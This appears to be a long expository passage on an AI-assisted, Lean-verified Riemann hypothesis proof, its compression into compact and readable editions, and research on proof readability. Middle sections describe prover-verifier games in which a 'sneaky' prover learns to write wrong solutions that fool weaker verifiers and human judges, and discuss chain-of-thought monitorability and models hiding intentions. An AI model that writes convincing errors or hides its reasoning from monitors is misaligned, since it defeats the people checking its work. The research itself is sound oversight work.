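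Both nanoda and con-leche read an exported copy of the proof, a 62-gigabyte file that contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered with either program.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so the company's AI had a part in checking its own work. The verdict came from conventional programs, though, not from Claude's judgment, and anyone can download the exported proof and repeat the checks. A false result would have had to get past several unrelated programs on many people's machines. Few if any mathematical results seem to have been confirmed by so many independent checks so soon after release.

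### Why trimming failed

Volunteers also tried to make the proof smaller. A project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that were missing from Mathlib.

The volunteers used automatic tools to delete everything the five theorems don't depend on. This removed only about 8% of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. Such tools can find only unused code, and there wasn't much of it. In the treemap's data, every file except the last is imported by at least one other. Most of the waste was in long-winded arguments that the final theorems did depend on. Suppose that one file proves a difficult general theorem and another uses only an easy special case of it. The tool keeps both files because both are in use, so somebody has to notice that a short, direct proof of the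 special case would do.

Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, published a far more drastic revision on 25 November with his colleagues and Claude, in a repository called *grh-lean*. He explained that they had replaced the definitions with what they stand for, which turned the proof into one long, flat sequence of steps. This let them see redundancies that had been spread across several files. They looked for simplifications in the sequence and then grouped the steps into definitions again.

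Some parts needed new arguments. Sernau's example was a part connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a statement about the number systems formed by adding roots of 1 to the fractions. The new proof avoids it. Sernau declined to say much more about the method. Claude wrote all the new code and documentation, and the researchers offered direction and suggestions.

### The compact and readable editions

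Sernau's team made the compact edition as short as they could, at about 76,000 lines of code in 792 files. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code in 801 files, with a clearer structure, much more explanatory text and navigation guides. Including comments and blank lines, the two editions come to 113,000 and 477,000 lines.

According to ITHome, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on a machine with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. The statements of the five theorems are unchanged. By 26 November Rubinstein had run the full set of checks on the compact edition, and all six kernels he used accepted it. Sutherland got the same result.

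Sernau's team could discard more than 99% of a proof that nobody fully understood, because Lean would reject the new version if they broke anything. Hariharan and his colleagues had the same safeguard when they shortened Gauss's code, but they removed only a quarter of it. The difference is probably due to both the wastefulness of Alpöge's original and progress in AI. Others might have shortened the proof too. One developer, quoted by ITHome, was using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription and claimed to have finished about 70% of a short version, in 35,000 lines, when Anthropic published.

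Sernau's team warned that only machines had checked the new proof. No mathematician had read all of it, and it still had no accompanying paper.

### The argument in outline

People understand the general shape of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who has been recording who has checked what, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well in his illustrated guide, RH atlas' *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026).

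The estimate concerns a sum over the prime powers up to a number *y*, in which each power of a prime *p* has a weight based on log *p*. The error is the difference between this sum and its expected value, which is given by a formula. Each zero of the zeta function contributes a wave to the error, and the height of the wave from a zero with real part 1/2 grows like the square root of *y*. A zero with real part 0.6 would contribute a wave that grows like *y*^0.6, which would eventually rise above *y*^0.55 however small it was at first.

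Alpöge and Claude's estimate rules this out. For any small positive number ε, it gives an upper bound of *y*^(1/2 + 9ε) on a combination of several such errors, for every *y* from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2) and for some arbitrarily large values of *Y*. The combination has positive weights, so the contributions of a zero can't cancel out. An upper bound is enough because a wave that goes down must also come up. Because many waves overlap, the proof uses the Mellin transform, a standard tool of analysis, to isolate one of them. If a zero had real part above 1/2, a small enough ε would give a contradiction, so no such zero exists.

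The last step uses a symmetry that Riemann already knew. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. Since there are no zeros to the right of the line, there can be none to the left, so they must all lie on it.

Naskręcki's project used two kernels to check separately that the estimate implies the hypothesis, which confirms that everything new and difficult is in the estimate. He lists the estimate's ingredients as chains of theta lifts, results on the symmetries of equations that come from automorphic forms, and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory.

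Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one central idea of the estimate, following a 15-step analysis that Rubinstein published. The proof constructs objects that must have large divisors but cannot be very large themselves. An elementary example shows how this conflict can limit the primes. The number of ways to choose 10 things out of 20 is 20!/(10! · 10!), or 184,756. It must be divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, because those primes divide 20! but not 10!. The product of 11, 13, 17 and 19 therefore can't be larger than 184,756, and it is 46,189. The same reasoning limits the primes between *n* and 2*n* for every *n*, since the number of ways to choose *n* things out of 2*n* is less than 4^*n*. Alpöge and Claude need a much sharper bound, and they get their objects from elliptic curves and theta functions.

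### Rubinstein's drafts and the longer expositions

Explaining why the estimate holds is much harder. Rubinstein posted a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page second version the next day. He wrote them with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and both drafts deal only with the zeta function.

The draft derives the Riemann Hypothesis from the main estimate and two further estimates about Dirichlet characters, the periodic sequences that define Dirichlet *L*-functions. Rubinstein proves the two further estimates from published theorems. He shows that the main estimate follows from thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but he doesn't prove any of them outright. He says which facts he takes from the Lean code and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses. He also works through the simplest case in full, which involves a figure-eight curve.

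The draft therefore explains how the parts of the proof fit together, but the hardest parts still depend on the machine check. Rubinstein numbers the gaps, so readers know exactly which parts they have to take on trust. Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper couldn't tell this, because the text differed from the code and the paper didn't mention it.

The rh-lean-roadmap project has published a much longer account, of 1,687 pages, and Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155. Both are meant to let a reader follow the argument step by step in ordinary mathematical language and to link it to the formal proof. Root.cz reported that AI did a significant share of the writing and that nobody had yet carried out a full independent review. Lean's check doesn't cover these texts, for the reasons that Bastounis and his colleagues gave in October. A mistake in one of them wouldn't cast doubt on the theorem,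 but it could mislead a reader about why the theorem is true.

On 29 November Axiom announced an extension of the proof to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number systems larger than the fractions, which Alpöge's theorems don't cover. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on three declared assumptions, which stand for published theorems. Somebody still has to confirm that the assumptions match those theorems. Being able to adapt a proof is normally a sign of understanding it, but if Axiom's AI system did most of the adapting, the extension shows little about how well any person understands the proof.

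### Where things stood at the end of November

Ten days after the announcement, nobody had claimed to have followed the whole argument. Many mathematicians could explain why the main estimate implies the hypothesis, and a few, including Rubinstein, could describe the strategy behind the estimate. Readers had raised minor objections about terminology and technical points but had reported no serious errors.

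Some benefits of the proof are available before anyone can explain it, while others depend on understanding it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true, and those that need only the version for Dirichlet *L*-functions now hold without that assumption. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who said that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

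The Clay Mathematics Institute, which counts the hypothesis among its Millennium Prize Problems, has made no exception for a proof in Lean. On 22 November, a day after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved", unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute considers a prize only if the solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have since passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge hadn't yet published a paper, so he can't receive the prize before the end of 2028.

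## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Sernau's team rewrote the existing Riemann proof as a readable edition. Researchers have also tried to train models to write readable solutions from the start, using a weaker model in place of a human reader. If that works, people could get readable output from a system without taking part in its training.

### The prover–verifier game

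*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game between two learning programs, a powerful but untrustworthy prover and a trustworthy but limited verifier. The prover sends the verifier a message about a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that is right. The prover's message is therefore helpful when the true answer is yes and deceptive when it is no, so the verifier does best if it relies only on what it can check.

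A good protocol is complete, meaning some message can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound, meaning no message can when the answer is no. A verifier that checks whether a number is composite by multiplying the proposed factors has both properties. People designed that protocol, but the two programs in the game have to find one.

Whether the prover and verifier can arrive at a complete and sound protocol depends on who commits first. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound protocols when the verifier must choose its rule before it sees the question, knowing that the prover will then respond as effectively as possible. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before choosing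 its rule, it can pick a fixed answer and never learn to check anything.

In one experiment, a verifier had to answer a question about the colour of a plus sign hidden in a 10×10 grid of red and blue cells, but could look at only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the position of the plus. If there was no plus of the right colour, it sent the position of the most similar patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and trained the prover further to fool it, with almost no success. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover whose goal was always to help it answer correctly. This verifier never learned to check, and a hostile prover could get it to accept every false claim.

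### One round of OpenAI's experiment

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, played the game with language models and school mathematics problems. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. Both prover and verifier came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing. A solution counted as correct if its final number matched the known answer.

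Each round has two phases. In the first, the researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. At the start, the incorrect solutions are the prover's ordinary mistakes.

In the second phase, the prover is prompted to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It writes several solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them. Any solution that scores at or below the average, correct or not, gets a reward of −1. For a solution that scores above the average, the size of the reward is the difference between its score and the average. The reward is positive if the solution is correct and the prover is helpful, or if the solution is wrong and the prover is sneaky. Otherwise it is negative. For example, if four solutions score 4, 3, 1 and 0, the average is 2. If only the first is correct, the helpful prover's rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1, and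 the sneaky prover's are −2, 1, −1 and −1.

The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models to their starting versions and start another round. The sneaky prover took longer in later rounds to find wrong solutions that scored this well.

The model's mistakes also changed. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two of the model's answers to the problem about Shawna's father. In round 1, the model correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but the first uses the wrong number. Another solution from round 3 made a more obvious mistake, giving November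 11 days.

If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, the verifier can also do well without checking whether they are correct. Kirchner and colleagues saw this risk when they tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness. The two kinds of solution remained easy to tell apart, and succeeding did not become consistently harder for the sneaky prover in later rounds.

The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When it had as much as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out that badly chosen settings caused the result.

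### The test with human judges

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, and nobody told them whether their judgments were right. The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover after different rounds, and from a model trained only to get the right answer. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

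Training for correctness alone made the solutions harder to judge. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI, the judges made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones. The decline was worst on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where a reader most needs to spot mistakes.

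With the helpful prover, the judges became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end they judged its solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The game therefore kept solutions as readable as they were before training, while the model got better at mathematics.

The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone, which would mean that the starting model's accuracy was roughly 40%.

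The judges also got worse at recognizing the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as the rounds went on. If this result holds, it is worrying, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Training that makes a model's correct solutions easy to check would also teach it to write wrong ones that people miss. But the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten judges, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because practice or fatigue may have affected the judges. Fatigue could have caused the decline, though practice would have hidden some of it. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

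In another variant, the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This suggests that readers benefit only if the prover is also rewarded for correct answers, though the human data again come from the pilot.

### Whether people were absent from the training

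The prover received no human feedback on which solutions were clear. The contractors only measured the result, and they found its solutions much easier to check than those of a model trained for correctness alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adapting to a limited checker can keep a model's writing readable without such feedback. A small model and a hurried person may have trouble with the same things, such as skipped steps. In the solution from round 5, the helpful prover works out each person's age in turn and shows where each number comes from, while the starting model's solution is only two lines long.

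However, the experiment provides little evidence about a system that knows nothing about people. Both models had learned from an enormous amount of human text and had some further training on mathematical writing, including proofs and derivations by people. The prompt also told the prover to "explain the solution to the user to maximize their understanding". The prover may therefore already have had a model of people, and the game may only have kept it from drifting away from a human way of writing. The researchers got similar training dynamics without the extra mathematical texts, but those models had still learned language from people.

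The networks that looked for the plus sign are closer to a restricted AI system. They learned from coloured grids alone, and anyone can understand the protocol they found. But Anil and colleagues built the verifier to look at only part of the grid, so a position was almost the only useful thing a prover could send. A stronger test would use two models that had learned a richer subject, such as algebra, without any human text, and ask people to judge the prover's messages.

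Applying the method to proofs would also require a different way to decide which solutions are correct. Kirchner and colleagues could compare final numbers, but a proof has no final number. A kernel can label formal proofs as valid, but the game would need labels for the readable proofs, and judging those is the hard part. They also used only one set of fairly easy problems. Giving readers 45 seconds is enough to measure whether they can check a solution, but not whether they could explain it or adapt it to another problem.

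### Separate models for solving and writing

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their experiment overestimated the loss of accuracy, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to write up the solution.

Kim and Lee did this with smaller models. They first train a solver only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and the reward penalizes the translator if it changes the answer or makes a wrong one convincing. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee give it the right answer so that it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

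On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%. The researchers' own version of the original game reached only 22.3%, so the loss of accuracy appeared again, and splitting the work removed it. They warn that combining the two tasks may not be the only cause, because the single prover also had no room to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the write-ups on people, and nobody else seems to have repeated OpenAI's test with human judges. They report only that the write-ups generally became shorter and more structured. The sample solution that OpenAI published grew longer, so length alone may be a poor guide to readability.

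The translator has to keep the solver's final answer, but it could reach that answer by a completely different argument, much as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code bound the same quantity differently. A reader can then check the answer but may learn nothing about how the solver found it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses the game without any training. One existing language model defends an answer to a difficult question, another examines it, and the system can withhold the answer depending on the second model's verdict. The exchange is meant to help decide when to trust an answer, and it doesn't have to be readable to people.

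### Reinforcement learning and the readability of reasoning

Safety researchers also want to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought) because it may reveal harmful plans. A translator's write-up can't replace it. Kirchner and colleagues warn against training the reasoning to be readable, since this could limit the model's performance and teach it to hide its intentions. But their experiment showed that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make solutions unintelligible if only the answer is rewarded. Later studies have looked for the same effect in larger models.

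One much-discussed finding turned out to be unreliable. A 2025 study had reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, often wrote gibberish while working on hard science questions. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score, which another AI model assigned, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original study. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with the first host and 48% with the second. The study's author accepted that faulty setups had contaminated the results. However, the post claims, from its author's own experience, that the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 becomes strange on hard questions.

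*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) also found R1 readable, with legibility scores above 99% for R1, two Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but cautions that this legibility may not last. The rater was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, although the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar scores.

Training can still make a model's reasoning harder to follow under some conditions. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from a 2025 research programme, further trained smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics. In several setups, the models reached high accuracy but their reasoning contained nonsensical fragments, especially at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often.

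Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by what a weak verifier can catch, while others ask an AI judge whether a person could follow the text. A text can make sense sentence by sentence and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. The paper therefore tested how much the reasoning of 12 models helped weaker ones. Across 85,000 samples, the reasoning of the best-performing and most efficient models helped least. R1's near-perfect score from a strong AI rater is compatible with this result, because such a rater can fill in the gaps itself.

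*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on how readable their models' reasoning is but define readability differently. It also cites evidence that this reasoning may be drifting away from ordinary language. The paper proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning unaided. An AI grader calibrated against human ratings would assign the score.

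## Measuring readability without reference to people

OpenAI's small verifier, which stood in for a reader, and the AI graders that score chains of thought had all learned from human text. Builders of a restricted AI system would want a measure of readability that a program can calculate from the text alone. Most candidates assume that readable texts are short or made of reusable parts. Philosophers have tried something similar with beauty. Blåsjö's *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty* contrasts a school that starts from the mathematician's experience with one, popular among analytic philosophers, that reduces beauty to objective notions such as symmetry or simplicity.

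### Description length

The description length of an object is the size of the shortest text or program that yields it in a given language. A string of a million 7s has a short description, because a one-line program prints it. A string of a million random digits almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The first million digits of π look just as random, but a short program computes them. No program can calculate description length in general, so people use the shortest description they can find.

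The length of the shortest description depends on the language it is written in. For programs the dependence is limited, because a translator from one language to another adds the same fixed length to every description. That hardly matters for a huge object, but for a ten-line argument the translator may be longer than the argument. For proofs there is no such limit. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, point out that rewriting a theory in an equally powerful formal system can lengthen its proofs beyond any computable bound.

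A common variant, the two-part code, adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. Suppose a list contains every even number up to 2,000 except 46 and 1,310. The hypothesis "even numbers up to 2,000" needs only two exceptions. The hypothesis "whole numbers up to 2,000" is just as short but needs more than a thousand. The total is lowest for a rule that is simple and covers most cases, which is roughly what people want from an explanation. FunSearch's preference for short code is a loose version of this idea.

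A short description of a proof can be useless to a reader. A program could go through all possible texts in order of length and print the first one that HOL Light's kernel accepts as a proof of a given theorem. The kernel has fewer than 500 lines, so every theorem that HOL Light can prove has a proof with a description of about 500 lines plus the statement. For nearly all interesting theorems, the program would not finish in the lifetime of the universe. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples also has a short description in this sense, since a few programs can regenerate it.

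The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that takes into account the running time of short descriptions. Aksenov and colleagues avoid long running times by allowing only one kind of compression, replacing a longer expression with a name. Anyone can unfold such a description quickly by putting the definitions back in.

### Shorter proofs

People who work with Lean often shorten proofs for fun, and several tools now do it automatically. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to shorten proofs written by other AI systems. One such proof, of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, had 4,357 lines and was 16 times as long as its informal counterpart. The model proposes shorter versions, Lean checks them, and the model then trains on the valid ones that are at least 20% shorter. It shortened proofs by an average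 of 87% on a set of competition problems and 57% on a set of harder university-level problems. One proof went from 1,097 tokens (words and symbols) to 76.

Gu and colleagues argue, surely correctly, that very long proofs are hard for people to understand. But the further benefits they measured were for machines, since many of the shortened proofs are faster to check and they make slightly better training data. The other tools have similar aims. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) describes an agent for a public set of 60 tasks, where the goal is to shorten a proof, reduce the computation needed to check it, and improve its compatibility with different versions of Lean.

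*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to rewrite Lean proofs written by people. One of its goals is to use as few tactics (the commands that build a Lean proof) as possible. One example is a theorem that something belongs to the product of two sets exactly when it is a pair with one member from each. The original proof takes the two directions in turn and names the members of the pair. The shortened proof tells Lean to simplify using five known facts and finish with an automatic search, so a reader learns which facts matter but not how they fit together.

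The shortened proof is also short only in its source text. A tactic counts as one step there, but it can generate hundreds of steps in the proof object that the kernel checks. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared a sample of OpenAI's published proofs with those in Mathlib and found that OpenAI's have more steps mainly because they call more automation.

The readable edition of the Riemann proof has about four times as many lines of code as the compact one, which is further evidence that shorter code isn't always more readable. Short statements can be hard to read too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines an OpenAI release of ten proofs in which people need to read only 223 lines, about 0.26% of the Lean code, to learn what the theorems state. One of the ten concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes about von Neumann algebras. Deciding whether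 its few lines express what Connes meant would take days of work by a specialist who also reads Lean fluently.

### Lemmas and reuse

A proof is modular if its parts can be understood separately and reused. The basic part is the lemma, an intermediate claim that we prove once and then rely on. Suppose that *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*. To show that *a* ≤ *c* + 1, we can first prove the lemma *a* ≤ *c*, from which the result follows at once. We can also leave out the lemma and write its proof where we would have used it.

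In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that the standard systems of logic never need lemmas. Without them, though, a proof has to repeat a lemma's proof each time the lemma is used. If a proof uses a lemma twice, that lemma uses another twice, and so on for 30 layers, the innermost proof appears more than a billion times. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that the growth can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. The philosopher George Boolos gave an example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Aryal found proofs in Mathlib that would become between 2^300 and 2^450 times longer without lemmas.

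Most lemmas don't shorten a proof, however. Writing out a proof of 10 symbols in three places takes 30 symbols. Stating it once as a lemma takes 14 in Aryal's count: 10 for the proof, 3 for the references to it and 1 for introducing the name. A lemma that is used only once always makes the proof longer. Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims inside Mathlib's proofs are used only once. People must have had other reasons for stating them, and helping the reader is an obvious one.

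Aryal also proposes a measure that needs no human-written library for comparison. A program removes all the intermediate claims from a proof, finds repeated pieces, and calculates how much space would be saved by stating each piece once. Mathlib's proofs achieved 73% of the possible saving, proofs from two human research projects 61%, OpenAI's proofs 31%, and Gauss's sphere-packing proof 14%. The gap narrows but remains among proofs that call no automation, where the figures are 86%, 82%, 55% and 33%, in the same order.

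The percentages make the potential savings look larger than they are. By Aryal's figures, the best choice of claims would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 10% on average, and Mathlib's by about 2%. If OpenAI's proofs are much harder to read than Mathlib's, this extra length can't be the main reason. The measure also counts only exact repetition within one proof. Mathematicians usually state a lemma in general form and apply it to different cases, which the program doesn't count as repetition.

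Researchers disagree on whether modularity should count for or against a proof. ImProver 2 can also optimize for modularity, which Ahuja and colleagues define roughly as the number of independent subproofs. In one example, the model expands a one-line proof that one system of logic is weaker than another. The new version first states that this holds if every axiom of the first system is an axiom of the second, then states that this condition is met. Many readers would probably prefer the new version, although both claims count as waste under Aryal's measure. Ahuja and colleagues call their measures "proxies" and have not validated them with reviewers.

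*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) treats a high number of claims stated inside proofs as a warning sign, because no other proof can use them. It compares six Lean libraries with Mathlib. The four written by AI systems have between 0.81 and 3.22 such claims per theorem, while Mathlib and the two other human-written libraries have between 0.21 and 0.64. In two of the AI-written libraries, at least half of the text is in results that only one other result uses, compared with a third in Mathlib.

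Some of these differences reflect the authors' goals. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which it reviews but doesn't expect anyone to build on. These have 0.89 claims per theorem, about as many as the AI libraries with the fewest. Reviewers evidently find them readable enough, so a proof can score low for reuse and still be readable. Asher and Pellegrino leave open whether their statistics track what reviewers mean by quality.

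When writing in ordinary language, AI systems also reuse earlier results less than people do. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Each proof could cite any earlier proposition. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Thomas Heath's standard English edition. When the models did cite propositions, they tended to choose ones further from the result they were proving. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". Part of the difference arises because the models had to list everything they used, while Heath often leaves the basics unstated.

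In this experiment, length and reuse rank the same proofs differently. GPT-6 Astra's proofs averaged 375 words, not much longer than Heath's 314 and far shorter than Claude Fable 5.1's 702. But GPT-6 Astra also cited the most results per proof and departed from Heath's route most often. Its proofs would therefore rank as the most human by length alone but among the least human by citations.

### Libraries that a program builds by compression

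A program can look for good parts if good parts are those that shorten the whole. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that does this while it solves programming tasks. In its "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, building them from a library of routines. In its "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that several of these programs share and adds them to the library. It also trains a neural network to guide the next search, using programs generated from the new library.

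The rule for adding a piece is a two-part code in which the library is the hypothesis. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026), which applies the method to descriptions of events, gives the quantity to minimize:

total length = length of the library + sum of the lengths of all programs, written with the library

A larger library makes each program shorter but takes up more space itself, so a new routine is worth adding only if it saves space in several programs.

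The system developed basic vocabularies for recursive programming, vector algebra and physics. It had no model of a reader, so this is good evidence that compression alone can produce concepts that people recognize. But people chose the tasks and the routines the system started with, and a library that shortens the answers to textbook exercises will tend to resemble the textbook. A restricted system that designs chips would find the routines that best shorten its own designs. Engineers might recognize some of them, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

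### Human mathematics as the compressible part

Aksenov and colleagues apply the idea to the whole of mathematics. They distinguish formal mathematics, which is everything one can validly deduce, from the tiny part that people discover and value. They argue that people value the part of formal mathematics that nested definitions and lemmas can compress.

Aksenov and colleagues use the way we write numbers as their model. With only the symbol 1, the number 999 takes 999 symbols. With names for 10 and 100, it takes 27 (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). Each further power of ten we name lets us write numbers about ten times as large with at most nine more symbols. A few names shorten strings much less when the order of symbols matters, because there are so many different strings that most contain nothing worth naming. They prove versions of both statements and ask which pattern Mathlib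 follows.

In one study, researchers unfolded the definitions and proofs of about 460,000 Mathlib entries down to basic symbols. As written, a typical entry has roughly 50 to 120 tokens, however many layers of definitions lie beneath it. Its unfolded length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest reaches about 10^104 symbols. In this respect Mathlib resembles whole numbers, which are short to write once a few powers of ten have names, more than arbitrary strings, most of which can't be shortened much by naming their parts. The researchers contrast Mathlib's entries with theorems stating that a particular typical logical formula has no solution. Mathematicians believe that such theorems, which are the kind SAT solvers prove, have no short proofs, whatever definitions one introduces.

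*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) concludes that AI systems exploring mathematics should look for compressible developments, because these are the most likely to be "fruitful and explicable". Even a system a billion times faster than a person could not handle a proof of 10^100 steps, so it too has reason to use definitions to shorten proofs. A system with limited resources would therefore produce some structure even if it were not designed to be readable. But its limits are much looser than a person's, as the original Riemann proof shows.

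The Mathlib data support only part of the thesis. They show that mathematics written and reviewed by people is compressible, but not that compressible mathematics is readable. Any large collection of nested routines would probably show the same doubling, including the AI libraries that Asher and Pellegrino criticize. Aksenov and colleagues did not measure an AI library.

Aksenov and colleagues also give a counterexample to one of their measures of how interesting a theorem is, the ratio of its proof's length to its statement's. Their example is the theorem that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than *k* symbols. One can define an enormous *k* in a few words, but every proof of the theorem has to be extremely long. The theorem therefore scores extremely high, though few people would find it that interesting. They say their measures have not yet been systematically compared with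 human judgements.

### Tests on readers

A few studies have asked people directly. In *Beauty is not simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) used methods from social psychology to analyse how mathematicians describe proofs, and found that the descriptions varied along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were "almost entirely unrelated", contrary to a long tradition of linking them. A system that optimized for simplicity might therefore produce proofs that mathematicians find easy to follow but do not admire.

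Admiration is a poor guide to understanding. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, had undergraduates rate the beauty of a proof and then measured their understanding in three ways. Students who said they understood the proof tended to rate it higher, but the two measures based on performance had almost no relation to the ratings.

Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested complexity more directly, using short lists of if-then rules like those that can explain a program's recommendation. They varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each conclusion and how often conditions recurred. They also varied whether a recurring combination of conditions had its own name, like a lemma, or appeared in full each time. They expected the names to save readers time.

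According to an earlier report on this work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), new names slowed readers down. Extra lines slowed them the most, and repeated conditions had a weaker effect. Accuracy changed much less than speed. Presumably the names slowed participants because they had to learn each one and had little chance to get used to it. Mathematicians who have used a term for years no longer have this difficulty. The finding may not carry over from a few lines of rules to a long proof, which needs names. But it shows that the same division into parts can help one reader and hinder another, depending on what they already know.

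Similar tests are possible for formal proofs. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 researchers and students who knew Lean compared anonymous pairs of formal proofs from Euclid's first book. They rated how faithfully each proof followed the textbook's steps, and proofs from one method scored clearly higher, averaging 4.52 against 3.68. A similar study could test whether proofs are easier to follow after a tool has shortened or restructured them. Nobody seems to have run one for ImProver 2 or ProofOptimizer.

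### Which measures are necessary or sufficient

Readability requires some limit on length, because nobody can read 17 million lines, let alone 200 terabytes. Long arguments also need modularity, since without lemmas and definitions they would exceed any limit. But a readable proof doesn't have to be the shortest one, as the readable Riemann edition shows, and a brief proof needs no lemmas.

These measures are not sufficient even together, as the earlier cases show. Strassen's seven products take seven short lines, which don't explain why seven are enough. Gonthier's four-colour proof needs only two lines for each configuration, yet nobody can say why such a set of configurations exists. In Alpöge's original Riemann code, nearly every file feeds into another, but nobody could read the code. AlphaZero's chess concepts used as few weights as possible, but the grandmasters learned them from positions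 and moves.

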